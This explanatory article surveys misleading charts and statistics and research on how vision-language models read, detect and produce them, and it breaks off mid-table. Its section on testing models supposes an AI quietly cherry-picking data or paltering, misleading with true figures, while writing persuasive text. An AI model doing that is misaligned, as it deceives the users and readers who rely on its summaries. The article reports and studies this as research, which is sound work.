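# Language models and misleading charts and statistics: what they detect and what they produce

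## How can a chart or a statistic mislead when every number in it is correct?

A misleading chart or statistic leads readers to a wrong conclusion about the data. Some contain false numbers, but many give a wrong impression of correct figures through the choice of where the axis starts, which years to show or what to compare. Darrell Huff collected newspaper examples in his 1954 book *How to Lie with Statistics*, and in the 1980s the statistician Edward Tufte proposed a way to measure the distortion.

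Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now both read and make charts, including misleading ones. People show a model a chart and ask what it means, or give it a table and ask for a chart and a write-up. A language model that also takes images as input is called a vision-language model, or in many papers a multimodal large language model (MLLM). Experiments on how these models read and make misleading charts borrow their ideas from older work on human readers and authors, and three small examples introduce most of those ideas.

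### A truncated axis

A shop sells 50 bicycles one year and 55 the next, a rise of 10%. On a bar chart whose value axis starts at zero, the second bar is a tenth taller than the first. If the axis starts at 45, the bars stand 5 and 10 units high, so the second is twice as tall, even though the labels still read 50 and 55. Chart designers call a value axis that does not start at zero a truncated axis. It makes differences between bars look larger than they are.

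Tufte's principle was that the sizes on the page should be "directly proportional to the quantities represented", as quoted in datavis.ca's *The Lie Factor*. He measured departures from it with the lie factor, the size of the effect shown in the graphic divided by the size of the effect in the data, both as percentage changes. A faithful chart has a lie factor of 1. For the bicycles it is 100% divided by 10%, or 10. For any two bars, if the first value is *v* and the axis starts at *c*, the lie factor works out to *v* / (*v* − *c*), whatever the second value is. Starting the bicycle chart's axis at 49 instead of 45 would raise its lie factor from 10 to 50.

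Tufte's best-known case was a newspaper graphic of American fuel-economy standards. The standard rose from 18 to 27.5 miles per gallon, or 53%, while the drawn size grew from 0.6 to 5.3, or 783%. Dividing the second percentage by the first gives a lie factor of 14.8. Lebedev's *Computing Lie Factor by Dividing Percentages* (2001) argued for dividing the ratios instead of the percentage changes. The graphic grew 8.83-fold and the data 1.53-fold, which gives a lie factor of 5.78. The bicycle chart would score 1.8 by this method. Another reader replied that Tufte invented the measure and had defined an effect as a percentage change. The graphic exaggerates under both formulas, but a lie factor means little unless the reader knows which formula was used.

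A chart whose axis starts above zero can exaggerate a change even for people who read its values correctly. Correll, Bertini and Franconeri (2019), in *Truncating the Y-Axis*, showed 40 paid online participants bar and line charts with axes starting at 0, 25% or 50%, and asked them to rate the size of the change on a five-point scale. The higher the axis started, the bigger the change seemed, and line charts were as susceptible as bar charts. In a second experiment, some of the bars had a visible break or faded out at the bottom to signal that part of the scale was missing, but this made no significant difference. In a third, participants had to type in the values of the bars before rating the change. They did not reliably overestimate the trend in the numbers, yet they still rated the change as bigger when the axis started higher. A test that checks only whether a model can read off the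 values may therefore not show whether the chart misleads it.

A truncated axis is often legitimate. Holm (2001), in *baseline for amount scale*, asked Tufte how to choose a baseline. Tufte answered that a time series should have one that shows the data, and that Huff's book was wrong on this point. One commenter gave the example of a patient's temperature, where a chart starting at zero would hide a fever. Correll and colleagues add stock prices, where a small movement can mean a lot of money, and industrial processes, where engineers care about the distance from a target value and zero has no special meaning.

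The lie factor can be a poor guide to whether a chart of global temperature is misleading. *The Lie Factor and the Baseline Paradox*, an article in the data-visualisation magazine Nightingale, puts the lie factor of an ordinary line chart of global warming at around 110. The political commentator Steven Hayward redrew the chart with an axis starting at zero. This brought the lie factor much closer to 1 but surely made the chart more misleading, because the warming became almost invisible.

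A common rule of thumb is that bars need a zero baseline, because their length represents the value, but lines do not. The experiments give that rule only weak support, since truncation made changes look larger in both. Correll and colleagues conclude that designers must decide how large a difference should look whatever type of chart they use, and that this depends on the subject. A program that flags every truncated axis as misleading will therefore flag many sound charts.

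### Relative and absolute risk

A correct percentage increase in risk can mislead when it is reported without the starting risk. Suppose a disease strikes 2 in every 10,000 people who do not take a certain drug and 3 in every 10,000 who do. A newspaper could correctly report that the drug raises the risk by 50% (the relative increase) or that it adds one case per 10,000 people (the absolute increase). The relative increase would also be 50% if the risk had gone from 20% to 30%, so a reader who sees only that figure cannot tell whether the danger is small or large.

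*Making sense of health statistics* (Gigerenzer, 2009) describes the harm a correct statistic can do. In 1995 a British drug-safety committee warned that a new type of contraceptive pill increased the risk of thrombosis by 100%. The underlying studies had found one case in every 7,000 women on the older pill and two in every 7,000 on the new one. Many women stopped taking the pill, and by one estimate 13,000 additional abortions followed in England and Wales the next year.

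*The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks* (Farmer, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment inside a real BBC News story about mushrooms and mild cognitive impairment. Some readers saw that eating mushrooms lowered the risk by 50%, and others saw that it lowered the risk from 19 in 100 to 9 in 100. The analysis included 1,093 people. Readers who had seen only the relative figure had to guess the absolute risks, and their median guesses of 17 and 9 in 100 were close to the correct figures. Individual guesses were much less accurate, with a median error of 11 cases per 100 on the higher risk. The median error was zero among readers who had seen the absolute figures and only had to recall them. The paper also cites an earlier survey in which 57% of patients would choose a medicine when its benefit was described in relative terms, compared with 15% when it was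 described in absolute terms.

Some statistics mislead even when their absolute values are shown. Gigerenzer imagines two groups of men who all die of prostate cancer at 70. Doctors find the cancer from symptoms at 67 in the first group and through screening at 60 in the second. Five-year survival, measured from diagnosis, is therefore 0% in the first group and 100% in the second, although screening did not extend anyone's life.

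### A chosen starting year

The third example is a series of five yearly figures: 14, 9, 10, 11, 13. The last value is 44% above the second and 7% below the first. Someone who wants to show growth starts the chart in the second year, and someone who wants to show decline compares the two ends. This is cherry-picking: showing only the part of the data that supports a claim. (Neither starting year is the correct one. The 14 may have been a freak, and a fair chart would show all five values and let the reader see that.)

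The four-year chart misleads even though its axis starts at zero, its bars are to scale, and its lie factor is exactly 1. A careful reader can recover the truth from the axis labels in the bicycle chart, but not from the four-year chart, because it omits the 14. A claim of "50% higher" without a starting risk also omits a number the reader needs. A program that has only the image can find a truncated axis by looking, but to suspect cherry-picking it has to consider what the chart leaves out.

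### Design misleaders and reasoning errors

Researchers use the term "misleader" for any feature of a chart or its caption that leads readers to a wrong conclusion about the data. The examples above are either design misleaders or reasoning errors. Design misleaders come from how the author draws the data, as with a truncated axis or a 3D effect. Reasoning errors come from what the author selects or infers, as with cherry-picking or treating correlation as causation, and they can occur even in a well-drawn chart.

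Two taxonomies underlie most of the work on models. For *Misinformed by Visualization* (2022), Lo, Gupta and colleagues searched the web and social media for terms such as "misleading chart" to find charts that people had complained about, and also gathered posts from a Reddit forum devoted to ugly charts. They examined 6,500 images, found problems in 1,143 charts and sorted the problems into 74 types, grouped by the stage at which they arise: choice of data, design, plotting, perception or interpretation. Truncated axes were the most common problem, followed by 3D effects. Cherry-picking, labelled "selective data", ranked tenth. Some of the 74 types, such as a missing title, confuse readers without misleading them. A later catalogue, *I Came Across a Junk* (2024), lists 76 flaws, including reasoning errors.

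A collection of complaints can contain only what somebody noticed, as Lo and colleagues acknowledge. For example, 11 of the 19 charts with an inverted axis in their sample were copies or variants of one notorious chart of gun deaths in Florida. In *Misleading Beyond Visual Tricks*, Lisnic, Polychronis and colleagues (2023) instead collected English-language Twitter posts about COVID-19 from May 2020 to September 2021, whether or not anyone had objected to them, and found 9,958 that contained a relevant chart. Their taxonomy is much shorter, with seven design misleaders and seven reasoning errors.

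| Family | Misleader | What the author does | Share of all posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Dual axis | Plots two series against two different scales | 5.4% |
| Design | Value as area or volume | Shows quantities by the size of shapes | 5.0% |
| Design | Truncated axis | Starts the value axis above zero | 1.2% |
| Design | Inverted axis | Runs an axis against the usual direction | 0.6% |
| Design | Unclear encoding | Leaves it uncertain what the marks stand for | 0.4% |
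| Design | Inappropriate encoding | Picks a chart type that does not suit the data | 0.2% |
| Design | Uneven binning | Groups values into ranges of unequal width | 0.1% |
| Reasoning | Causal inference | Reads cause into a correlation or a sequence of events | 6.9% |
| Reasoning | Cherry-picking | Shows only the places or dates that fit the claim | 5.8% |
| Reasoning | Arbitrary threshold | Judges a figure against a home-made cut-off | 4.5% |
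| Reasoning | Data validity | Alleges flaws in sound data, or ignores real ones | 1.5% |
| Reasoning | Statistical nuance | Ignores base rates, control groups or the like | 1.1% |
| Reasoning | Misrepresented study | Overstates a scientific result | 0.3% |
| Reasoning | Incorrect reading | Misreads what the chart shows | 0.1% |

Most of the posts passed on figures, but 1,539 used a chart to argue for something. Visualization Design Lab's *How People Actually Lie With Charts* (2023), the team's summary for general readers, reports that 84% of these argumentative posts contained a reasoning error. Only 11% of the posts with a reasoning error had a chart that broke a design rule, compared with 13% of those without a reasoning error, so bad design was no more common where the argument was bad. More than half of the charts in the argumentative posts were screenshots from reputable sources such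 as government agencies and news organisations.

One such post compared American case curves for July to mid-August of 2020 and 2021, and suggested that the higher 2021 curve showed vaccination had failed. The chosen weeks left out a steep fall in cases in the spring of 2021. Another post used an official chart of an outbreak in Barnstable County, Massachusetts, where most of the infected were vaccinated, to call the vaccinated "super-spreaders". But perhaps 95% of the population there was vaccinated, so most cases could be among the vaccinated even if vaccination worked. For example, if 950 of 1,000 people are vaccinated, and the disease infects 2% of them and 10% of the rest, there will be 19 vaccinated cases and 5 unvaccinated ones, even though vaccination has cut the risk to a fifth.

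The main result follows partly from a definition. Lisnic and colleagues first had four people rate how deceptive 400 posts were, but abandoned this approach because the raters agreed so little. They then counted a post as misleading if it argued for a view and contained a reasoning error. By that definition, every misleading post has a reasoning error, and a neutral post with a badly truncated axis never counts, even though, as they acknowledge, it may well fool its readers. The definition does not determine how often bad design accompanies bad reasoning. They found that it seldom does, and that bad design is no more common in misleading posts than in others. Whether the same holds beyond Twitter and the pandemic is unknown, though they expect it to hold for other subjects where people use data to argue over policy.

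Reasoning errors appeared in posts on both political sides, including some whose conclusions were true. Of the posts that argued against measures such as masks and vaccines, 95% contained errors, compared with 62% of those that argued for them. One post tried to prove that vaccines work by pointing to a single death among 102,000 vaccinated people. The vaccines did work, but the chart could not show this because it gave no figure for unvaccinated people.

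### Paltering

Paltering means misleading someone with true statements. It differs from lying, which requires a false statement, and from keeping quiet. A manager who knows about the 14 and writes "up 44% in three years" is paltering. Huff described the same idea without using the word when he wrote of a truncated chart, "Nothing has been falsified—except the impression that it gives." *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* includes reporting accurate relative risks that make small benefits look large, and Gigerenzer thinks such opaque framing is often a deliberate tactic.

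Misleading charts are often, but not always, made to deceive, and the chart alone rarely shows whether its author meant to. *True (VIS) Lies* (Blasilli and Angelini, 2026) lists nine reasons why an author might produce a misleading chart. Five are deliberate, such as selective reporting, and four are innocent, such as ignorance of good practice or lack of space. The same truncated axis could come from either group. Paltering, which is misleading with true statements, normally implies intent, but *When Visuals Aren't the Problem* (Lalai, Shah and colleagues), which tests vision-language models, adopts a definition of misleading charts that applies with or without an intent to deceive. This definition is useful for studying models because researchers can establish that a model's chart misleads without first deciding whether a model can intend anything, a matter on which definitions of deception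 differ.

### Four questions about models

Studies of models and misleading numbers can seem to contradict one another when they have measured different things. There are four separate questions, and the five-year series can illustrate all of them.

To test whether a misleading chart fools a model, a researcher shows the model a chart of the last four years and asks an ordinary question about the data, such as whether the figure has been growing over the long run. The researcher gives no warning and scores how often the model draws the misleading conclusion. Human readers often fail such tests too.

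A recognition test asks a model whether a chart is misleading, and may also ask what makes it misleading. *Is this chart lying to me?* (Tonglet, Zimny and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a separate task from the earlier question-answering tests. A model could fall for a chart when asked about its content and still spot the flaw when asked to look for one. How much help the model gets also matters. Blasilli and Angelini gave their models no hint in one condition, told them the chart was misleading in another, and also supplied the list of errors in a third. A fair test of recognition also has to include sound charts, since a model that calls every chart misleading will catch all the bad ones.

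To test whether a model can produce a misleading chart or statistic, the researcher gives it all five values and tells it to make the growth look as strong as possible, or simply to mislead. Success shows that the model can do this when asked, but provides little evidence of what it does for people who ask for something else.

To test whether a language model misleads without being told to, researchers need an instruction that an honest person could carry out honestly, such as writing a persuasive letter to donors or finding the most interesting result in a table. If the model then starts a series at 9 and leaves out an earlier value of 14, it has done so without being asked. It is still hard to say how much selection a request to persuade already permits, because a human fundraiser would also lead with the good years.

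## Do misleading charts fool the models that read them?

Misleading charts fool most vision-language models that researchers have tested with ordinary questions about the data. *Protecting multimodal large language models against misleading visualizations* (Tonglet, Tuytelaars and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy on misleading charts fell, on average, to the level of random guessing. Newer models score well above that level but still do far worse on misleading charts than on sound ones.

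### Scores no better than guessing

Tonglet and colleagues compiled 143 questions about misleading charts and 124 about sound ones. CALVI, a test designed for people, supplied 45 questions about misleading charts and 15 about sound ones. *CHARTOM* (Bharti, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) supplied 56 questions about the data, each asked of a misleading chart and a sound one. It also includes questions about whether a chart would mislead a human reader, but those aren't relevant here. The remaining sound charts came from VLAT, a standard test of chart reading for people. The remaining misleading charts were 42 real ones collected by Lo and colleagues, for which Tonglet's team wrote its own questions.

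The 19 models date from 2023 and 2024 and range from small open models to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On average they answered 50.3% of the questions about sound charts correctly and 26.4% of those about misleading charts, where guessing would have scored 25.6%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with 71.8% on sound charts and 39.9% on misleading ones.

People find these charts hard too. *Benchmarking Visual Language Models on Standardized Visualization Literacy Tests* (Pandey and Ottley, 2025) reports that 497 people took CALVI, each answering 15 questions about misleading charts and 15 about sound ones. Their scores on the misleading charts ranged from 0% to 93%. CHARTOM's human scores come from 68 people, according to the survey *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (2026). The model averages below exclude Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Tonglet and colleagues added later.

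| Who answered | CALVI, sound | CALVI, misleading | CHARTOM, sound | CHARTOM, misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80% | 39% | 89% | 49% |
| Models (average of 18) | 51% | 24% | 47% | 21% |

People's scores fell by about 40 percentage points when the charts were misleading, and the models' scores fell by about 26. The smaller drop doesn't mean the models are harder to fool, because their scores started much lower, closer to guessing, and had less room to fall.

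Pandey and Ottley tested four models on CALVI's misleading charts, ten times each. Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 30.0%, GPT-4o 28.2%, Llama 3.2 Vision 24.4% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 21.8%. Claude scored highest of the four on VLAT's sound charts, with 67.9% against a human average of 65.5%, but lowest on the misleading ones. It came first in the larger test by Tonglet and colleagues, so small differences between models on these tests mean little, and the low scores of all four are the more reliable result.

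### Do the wrong answers follow the misleader?

A model can get a question wrong because the chart misled it or because it reads charts badly in general, and a score of 26% does not distinguish between the two. *Unmasking Deceptive Visuals* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) introduced a larger test, Misleading ChartQA. Each multiple-choice question includes a wrong answer that the chart's misleading feature suggests and other wrong answers that it doesn't.

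Four visualisation experts chose 21 misleaders and matched them with ten chart types, which gave 60 combinations. They wrote or adapted questions for each combination, and GPT-4o then produced variants by changing the chart's code, its data and the question. Another GPT-4o module checked whether each variant still contained the intended misleader, and experts and twenty PhD students removed the faulty ones, leaving 3,026 questions.

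*Unmasking Deceptive Visuals* tested 16 models (24 in the published version) on a sample of 605 questions. The best, InternVL2.5-78B, answered 48.0% correctly, compared with 34.9% for GPT-4o and 34.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o chose the answer suggested by the chart's misleading design 38.4% of the time and another wrong answer 26.7% of the time. Random guessing would have given 25.4% and 49.2%. So GPT-4o was good at ruling out answers unrelated to the chart, but it often chose the one the chart was designed to suggest.

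This pattern was strongest for axes that run in an unusual direction, such as a vertical axis with zero at the top. Averaged over the models, 67% of answers were the wrong answer that the misleading design suggests, 24% were correct and 9% were wrong in some other way. The models evidently read the line or bars as if the axis were normal.

### The same data drawn in two ways

Another way to isolate the effect of a misleader is to draw the same data twice. For example, the bicycle chart can be drawn once with its axis starting at zero and once with it starting at 45. The reader rates the size of the rise in each version on a scale from "a little" to "a lot". Nobody has to decide which rating is correct, because a consistent reader must give the same data the same rating, and any systematic difference comes from the design.

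Tonglet and colleagues used four such pairs, which earlier researchers had already shown to people. The models gave higher ratings when the axis was truncated, for both bars and lines. Differences for a bubble chart and a 3D pie chart were not statistically significant. The average shift was about as large as in people. With only four pairs, though, the test can show that truncation affects models but provides little evidence about how a given misleader works across different charts.

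Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Chart Deception*, scaled the method up to 800 pairs of charts, 100 for each of eight design misleaders. They drew each real data table once faithfully and once misleadingly, then asked ten models the same neutral question about both versions, with seven possible answers. An inverted axis shifted the answers of all ten models. Stretching or squashing the chart affected nine, a truncated axis seven, and a 3D pie chart only three. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least affected of the well-known models, but three of the eight misleaders still changed its answers.

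A changed answer is not always a worse one. A model might misread the faithful chart and then land nearer the truth on the misleading version. Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Chart Deception in Vision–Language Models*, therefore computed the right answer from the data and measured how much further from it the misleading chart pushed the model. If the answers are numbered 1 to 7, *G* is the right one, *O* the model's answer to the faithful (original) chart and *M* its answer to the misleading chart, each pair contributes

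|*M* − *G*| − |*O* − *G*|

and the average over all pairs is the Deception Score. Suppose the right answer is 3, and the model answers 4 for the faithful chart and 6 for the misleading one. Its error has grown from 1 to 3, so the pair contributes 2.

Inverted axes again had the largest effect. They moved GPT-4o's answers 1.97 steps further from the truth on the seven-step scale, and those of most other models by similar amounts, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's by only 0.18. Across all eight misleaders, the scores ranged from 0.10 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.64 for Qwen3-VL-8B, with GPT-4o at 0.50. Truncated axes had shifted Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers in the 2025 experiment but had no measurable effect on them here, so the result seems to depend on the particular charts.

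A weak model can also get a low Deception Score. A model that gives the same answer to every chart scores exactly zero, because no misleader can change its answer. Interpreting the score therefore also requires the model's error on the faithful charts.

### Which misleaders work on models

Inverted axes are especially hard for models in nearly every test. Pandey and Ottley found that people answered about half of CALVI's questions on unusual axis directions correctly, while the four models answered between 8% and 18% correctly. Truncated axes are also hard. In the test by Tonglet and colleagues, the models answered 23.5% of the questions about truncated axes correctly and 27.4% of those about inverted ones. These two figures are fairly reliable because the two misleaders account for 47 of the 143 questions.

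Models and people do not always fall for the same charts. When a chart showed values as areas, people answered 91.5% of the questions correctly and the models 5.6%. On charts with two value axes, the models did better, with 35.4% correct against 16.1% for people. A chart that a human editor finds clear may therefore still mislead a model.

Other figures in these breakdowns are much less reliable. Overplotting (so many points that they hide one another) and missing data were each tested with only one question. The models scored 0% on the first and 5.6% on the second, which means that one of the 18 models got it right.

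Some of the high scores also need careful interpretation. Three of the four models that Pandey and Ottley tested correctly answered every question about missing normalisation, where a chart shows totals although the question needs rates. People got about 10% right. This gap doesn't necessarily mean that the models understand rates better, because many of these questions offer "cannot be inferred" as an answer. *Adaptive Assessment of Visualization Literacy* (2023), which presents a shorter form of CALVI, notes that this option is very likely to be correct when it appears with a misleading chart, so a cautious model could do well without noticing what was wrong.

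### Why skill on ordinary charts did not carry over

By 2024 the best models correctly answered around 90% of the questions in ChartQA, the usual benchmark for non-misleading charts. Tonglet and colleagues found that a model's ChartQA score was a poor guide to how well it handled misleading charts. The two models that scored highest on CALVI's misleading charts were among the three worst on ChartQA.

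The most likely reason is that the picture and the numbers match on a sound chart. A model can answer correctly by assuming that the taller bar has the larger value, without checking the axis, or by copying the numbers printed on the bars and ignoring their heights. Both shortcuts score as well as careful reading on a benchmark of sound charts. On a chart with an inverted axis, the line falls while the values rise, so a model that relies on the slope gives the opposite of the right answer.

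*Navigating the Mirage* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives much the same explanation, that models favour the overall slope of a line or the relative heights of bars over details such as the values on the axis. The trap answers in Misleading ChartQA and the outsized effect of inverted axes both fit this account. It is still inferred from the models' answers, since none of these experiments looked inside a model to see what it relied on. *ChartMuseum* (2025), another benchmark, found a related weakness in that models fall short on visual reasoning that is hard to do in text, and they get worse as charts become visually more complex, while people hold steady.

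General skill helps somewhat. In the test by Tonglet and colleagues, the four models that scored best on misleading charts were also the four best on sound charts. But much of their lead came from the real charts, where they may have learned the answers in training.

### When the model already knows the answer

The models did better on the 42 real misleading charts (33.5%) than on the charts of invented data in CALVI (24%) or CHARTOM (21%). The real charts date from 2022 or earlier, and the models' training data extend past 2022. A model trained on text about gun deaths in Florida, for example, can answer whether they rose or fell without interpreting the chart's inverted axis.

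To check this, Tonglet and colleagues took the 22 of the 42 questions that could be answered from general knowledge and reworded them to make sense without the chart. GPT-4o answered 77% of them correctly with the chart and 50% without it, which is well above guessing because each question had three or four options. The experiment does not rule out that the real charts were also easier to read.

Knowledge of this kind protects a model from being misled by an old chart on a famous subject, but not by a chart of last month's sales or a new survey, which are the sort of data people usually want a model to read. A test built from well-known charts will therefore make models look more resistant than they are in ordinary use. Invented data avoid this problem. Mahbub and colleagues also avoid it by comparing two charts of the same table, because whatever the model knows about the subject applies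 equally to both.

### Taking the data out of the picture

Tonglet and colleagues tested six ways to protect models from misleading charts without retraining them. Two worked, and both start by extracting the numbers from the chart.

In table-based question answering, the vision-language model converts the chart into a table of its underlying data. A second, text-only model then answers the question from the table alone. In the bicycle example, it would receive only the numbers 50 and 55, without the truncated axis. The team tried this with three mid-sized models, Qwen2VL-7B, Ovis1.6-9B and InternVL2.5-8B. Their accuracy on misleading charts rose by between 15.4 and 19.6 percentage points, to between 39.9% and 44.1%.

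To redraw a chart, the text-only model uses the extracted table to write a short plotting program, and the vision-language model answers the question from the new chart. If the program fails to run, the vision-language model uses the original chart. The plotting software's default settings do not invert axes or space tick marks unevenly, so redrawing removes those misleaders. Redrawing raised the accuracy of Ovis1.6-9B from 24.5% to 39.2% and that of Qwen2VL-7B from 22.4% to 32.2%, but it made almost no difference to InternVL2.5-8B. The method cannot handle maps.

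Using extracted tables lowered the accuracy of two of the three models on sound charts, by up to about 9 points, mostly because the tables contained wrong values or left something out. Redrawing caused no significant loss on these charts, so it is the safer choice when most of the charts are sound, as they usually are.

How much either repair can help depends on whether the model can extract the right numbers from the chart. The team checked InternVL2.5-8B's tables by hand and found that the model had extracted the data correctly from 81% of the charts with truncated axes, but from only 15% of those with inverted axes, 8% of those with 3D effects and none of those with two value axes. Like the people whom Correll and colleagues tested, models can often read the values off a truncated chart and still answer the question based on how the bars look.

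Some misleading features survive when a chart is converted to a table. If the chart's categories are in a misleading order, the table's rows will be too. If a forecast has no margin of error in the chart, it will have none in the table. Cherry-picking also survives. If a chart shows only the last four years of the series 14, 9, 10, 11, 13, the table will lack the 14, and so will any chart redrawn from it.

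A few of the gains were also due to luck. When the right answer was "not enough information", a model sometimes chose it because the extracted table was missing data. In a sample of 30 misleading charts, 10 answers based on tables from DePlot, a small table-extraction program, were correct, but 6 of those 10 relied on faulty tables.

The four fixes that failed all kept the misleading chart in the model's input. Adding the extracted table, the axis labels, or both gave no significant improvement, and the models kept relying on the image. A warning that named the exact flaw added at most 4.9 points, and in real use nobody would know in advance which warning to give.

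### Later attempts at a remedy

Both repairs, answering from a table and redrawing the chart, may help only weak models. When Tonglet and colleagues applied table-based answering to GPT-5-mini, a much stronger model from 2025, its accuracy fell by 9.1 points on misleading charts and by 20.1 on sound ones. The text-only model that answered from the table was worse at reasoning than GPT-5-mini. Redrawing changed little. Zhang and colleagues tried both methods on Qwen3-VL-8B with Misleading ChartQA and found that tables added 3.6 points and redrawing subtracted 1.3. The gain from tables is doubtful, because they report two scores for the unaided model, 45.6% and 52.1%, and the 49.2% scored with tables is higher than only the first.

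Chen and colleagues tried to make models examine charts more closely. They gave the model a checklist of chart parts that often mislead, and they prompted it to mark suspicious regions and explain what was wrong. A script drew boxes around those regions, and the model then answered the question using both the original and the marked chart. The method raised the accuracy of OpenAI's o1 from 34.4% to 42.7%, but it added less than a percentage point for InternVL2.5-78B, the best model, and lowered the accuracy of some small models. More than half of the failures the team inspected involved boxes in the wrong place. Even when a model found and explained the right region, it got the question wrong about a third of the time.

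The later study by Mahbub and colleagues had a model write a structured description of the chart, including its data, scales and axis directions, without any mention of deception. The model then answered using both the chart and the description. GPT-4o's Deception Score fell from 0.50 to 0.26 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.10 to 0.02. This seems to conflict with the finding that a table beside the chart does not help. One possible reason for the difference is that a table leaves out the direction of the axis, which a reader of an inverted chart needs to know. Another is that stronger models make better use of what they extract. Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes recorded that an axis was inverted and then answered as if it were not, and its overall score got slightly worse.

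Zhang and colleagues combine several of these ideas. One model inspects enlarged crops of the title, legend and axes without seeing the question, so the question can't bias what it finds. Separate software turns the chart's text and numbers into a table. In the final step, a model weighs the first model's findings and the table, and must explain why the answer the misleader suggests is wrong. This method raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy on Misleading ChartQA from 70.5% to 81.3%. The team also trained Qwen3-VL-8B for the final step, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a penalty of 2 for the misleader's answer. Its accuracy rose from 45.6% to 74.4%.

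The training questions came from the same benchmark as the test questions, so some of that gain may come from the model learning the benchmark's style. But training also raised the model's score from 35.5% to 64.6% on 110 misleading charts from other studies, which suggests that it learned something more general.

### Newer models

Models have improved a great deal since the first of these tests. Tonglet and colleagues report that GPT-5-mini answered 53.2% of their questions about misleading charts correctly, twice the average of the earlier models, but it scored 81.5% on sound charts. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 70.5% on Misleading ChartQA without aid. The best model a year earlier scored 48.0%, though a different team tested it on a different sample of questions. When Gemini answered incorrectly, it still chose the answer suggested by the misleader about twice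 as often as any other wrong answer.

In the most recent experiment, *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models as web agents, which browse pages and fill in forms on a user's behalf. In each task, the agent looked at a chart on a dashboard and then chose an action, such as giving one region priority. One action followed from the data, one followed from the chart's misleading feature, and one was irrelevant. Each of the 140 tasks had a sound version and a misleading version, which differed only in the chart.

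| Model | Success with sound charts | Success with misleading charts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.0% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.6-SOL | 83.6% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.9% | 48.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60.7% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.6% | 36.4% |
| Average of all 13 | 77.4% | 43.2% |

In 689 cases, an agent succeeded with the sound chart and failed with the misleading one. In 616 of them, or 89%, it took the action that the misleader suggested. Chance can explain only a small share of these failures, because the reverse, success with only the misleading chart, happened about 67 times. Skill with sound charts was again a poor predictor of skill with misleading ones. GPT-5.5 beat Claude Haiku 4.5 by 23 points on sound charts but lost to it by almost 9 on misleading ones.

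A general warning about misleading charts raised the average success rate of six models from 40.8% to 45.6%, though most of them changed little and some got worse. Li and colleagues also gave GPT-5.4 a written procedure for checking chart evidence. The model then succeeded on 20 tasks it had failed without the procedure, but it failed 17 others that it had previously completed.

The tasks do not show how often an agent would go wrong on the open web, because the team drew its charts mainly from earlier collections of misleading charts, including those of Chen and of Mahbub and their colleagues, and kept only the ones that could plausibly lead to a wrong action. Reviewers checked that the right answer could still be worked out from each chart.

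None of these studies tested newer models such as GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4, so how well they read misleading charts is unknown. The progress from 2024 to 2026 gives some reason to expect better scores, but less reason to expect that the gap between misleading and sound charts has closed. Even Claude Opus 4.8, which coped best with misleading charts in the web-agent test, did 31 points worse with them than with sound ones.

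## Can models tell a misleading chart from a sound one?

Vision-language models catch most misleading charts when someone asks them to check, but they also call many sound charts misleading. On a benchmark of real charts, OpenAI's o3 caught 90% of the misleading ones and wrongly flagged about 31% of the sound ones. On a set of social-media posts, GPT-5.4 caught 86% and wrongly flagged 67%. If only a small share of the charts people see are misleading, most flags from either model would be wrong.

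### The first tests

Lo and Qu (2024), in *How Good (Or Bad) Are LLMs at Detecting Misleading Visualizations?*, tried nine prompts on four models: ChatGPT (a version of GPT-4 that accepts images), Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and the small open model LLaVA-NeXT. The misleading charts came from the collection that Lo and colleagues used to build their taxonomy. The 24 sound charts came from sources such as news organisations and governments. Lo and Qu used half of the charts to write the prompts and the other half to test them.

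The first prompt asked whether the chart showed its data truthfully or misleadingly. All four models flagged all 15 misleading test charts, but they also flagged most of the 12 sound ones. ChatGPT judged three of the sound charts truthful, Copilot and LLaVA-NeXT one each, and Gemini none. The second prompt offered a five-point scale, with a middle option for charts that gave too little information. Copilot chose the middle option for 21 of the 27 charts, and no model judged more charts correctly than it had with the first prompt.

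The third prompt began with factual questions, such as whether the chart had a title and whether its axis started at zero, and then listed five rules for the model to check. ChatGPT named the actual flaw in 14 of the 15 misleading charts, up from 7, though the prompt had supplied the names of the flaws. It still flagged 9 of the 12 sound charts as misleading.

The next three prompts covered ten flaws and asked the model to classify any it found as major, minor or possible. A chart counted as flagged if the model listed a major flaw. With only a checklist, ChatGPT caught 25 of 30 misleading charts and wrongly flagged 6 of 12 sound ones. When factual questions came before the checklist, it caught 20 and wrongly flagged 1. Models sometimes skipped those questions, so the sixth prompt spread them over three rounds of conversation. ChatGPT then caught 16 and again wrongly flagged 1. These counts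 are rough because there were so few sound charts, but they suggest the extra questions mostly replaced false alarms with misses.

The last three prompts covered 21 flaws. The seventh used more rounds of questions, and the eighth asked for a list of flaws straight away. In the ninth, later questions depended on earlier answers, so it did not ask about the axes of a pie chart. The ninth produced fewer flags than the seventh, but the right flaw was among them less often. With the eighth, Copilot reported a major flaw in 74 of the 75 test charts, and the one it cleared was misleading. Its F1 score, a common measure that combines recall and precision, was still about 0.91 out of 1, because 63 of the 75 charts were misleading and a detector that flags everything can score well on such a set.

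In *Can GPT-4 Models Detect Misleading Visualizations?*, Alexander, Nanda and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4V, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on one misleader at a time. They used the COVID-19 posts that Lisnic and colleagues had labelled, with 1,618 cases of a misleader and as many posts without any. Each model rated its certainty that a post contained the named misleader from 0 to 100. The models received only the chart for design misleaders, and also the text of the post for reasoning errors.

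The measure was the AUC (area under the ROC curve). It is the probability that a model gives a higher certainty to a random post with the misleader than to a random post without it, counting ties as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. GPT-4o did best overall, and its results depended heavily on the prompt:

| What the prompt gave besides the misleader's name | Design misleaders | Reasoning errors | All |
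|---|---|---|---|
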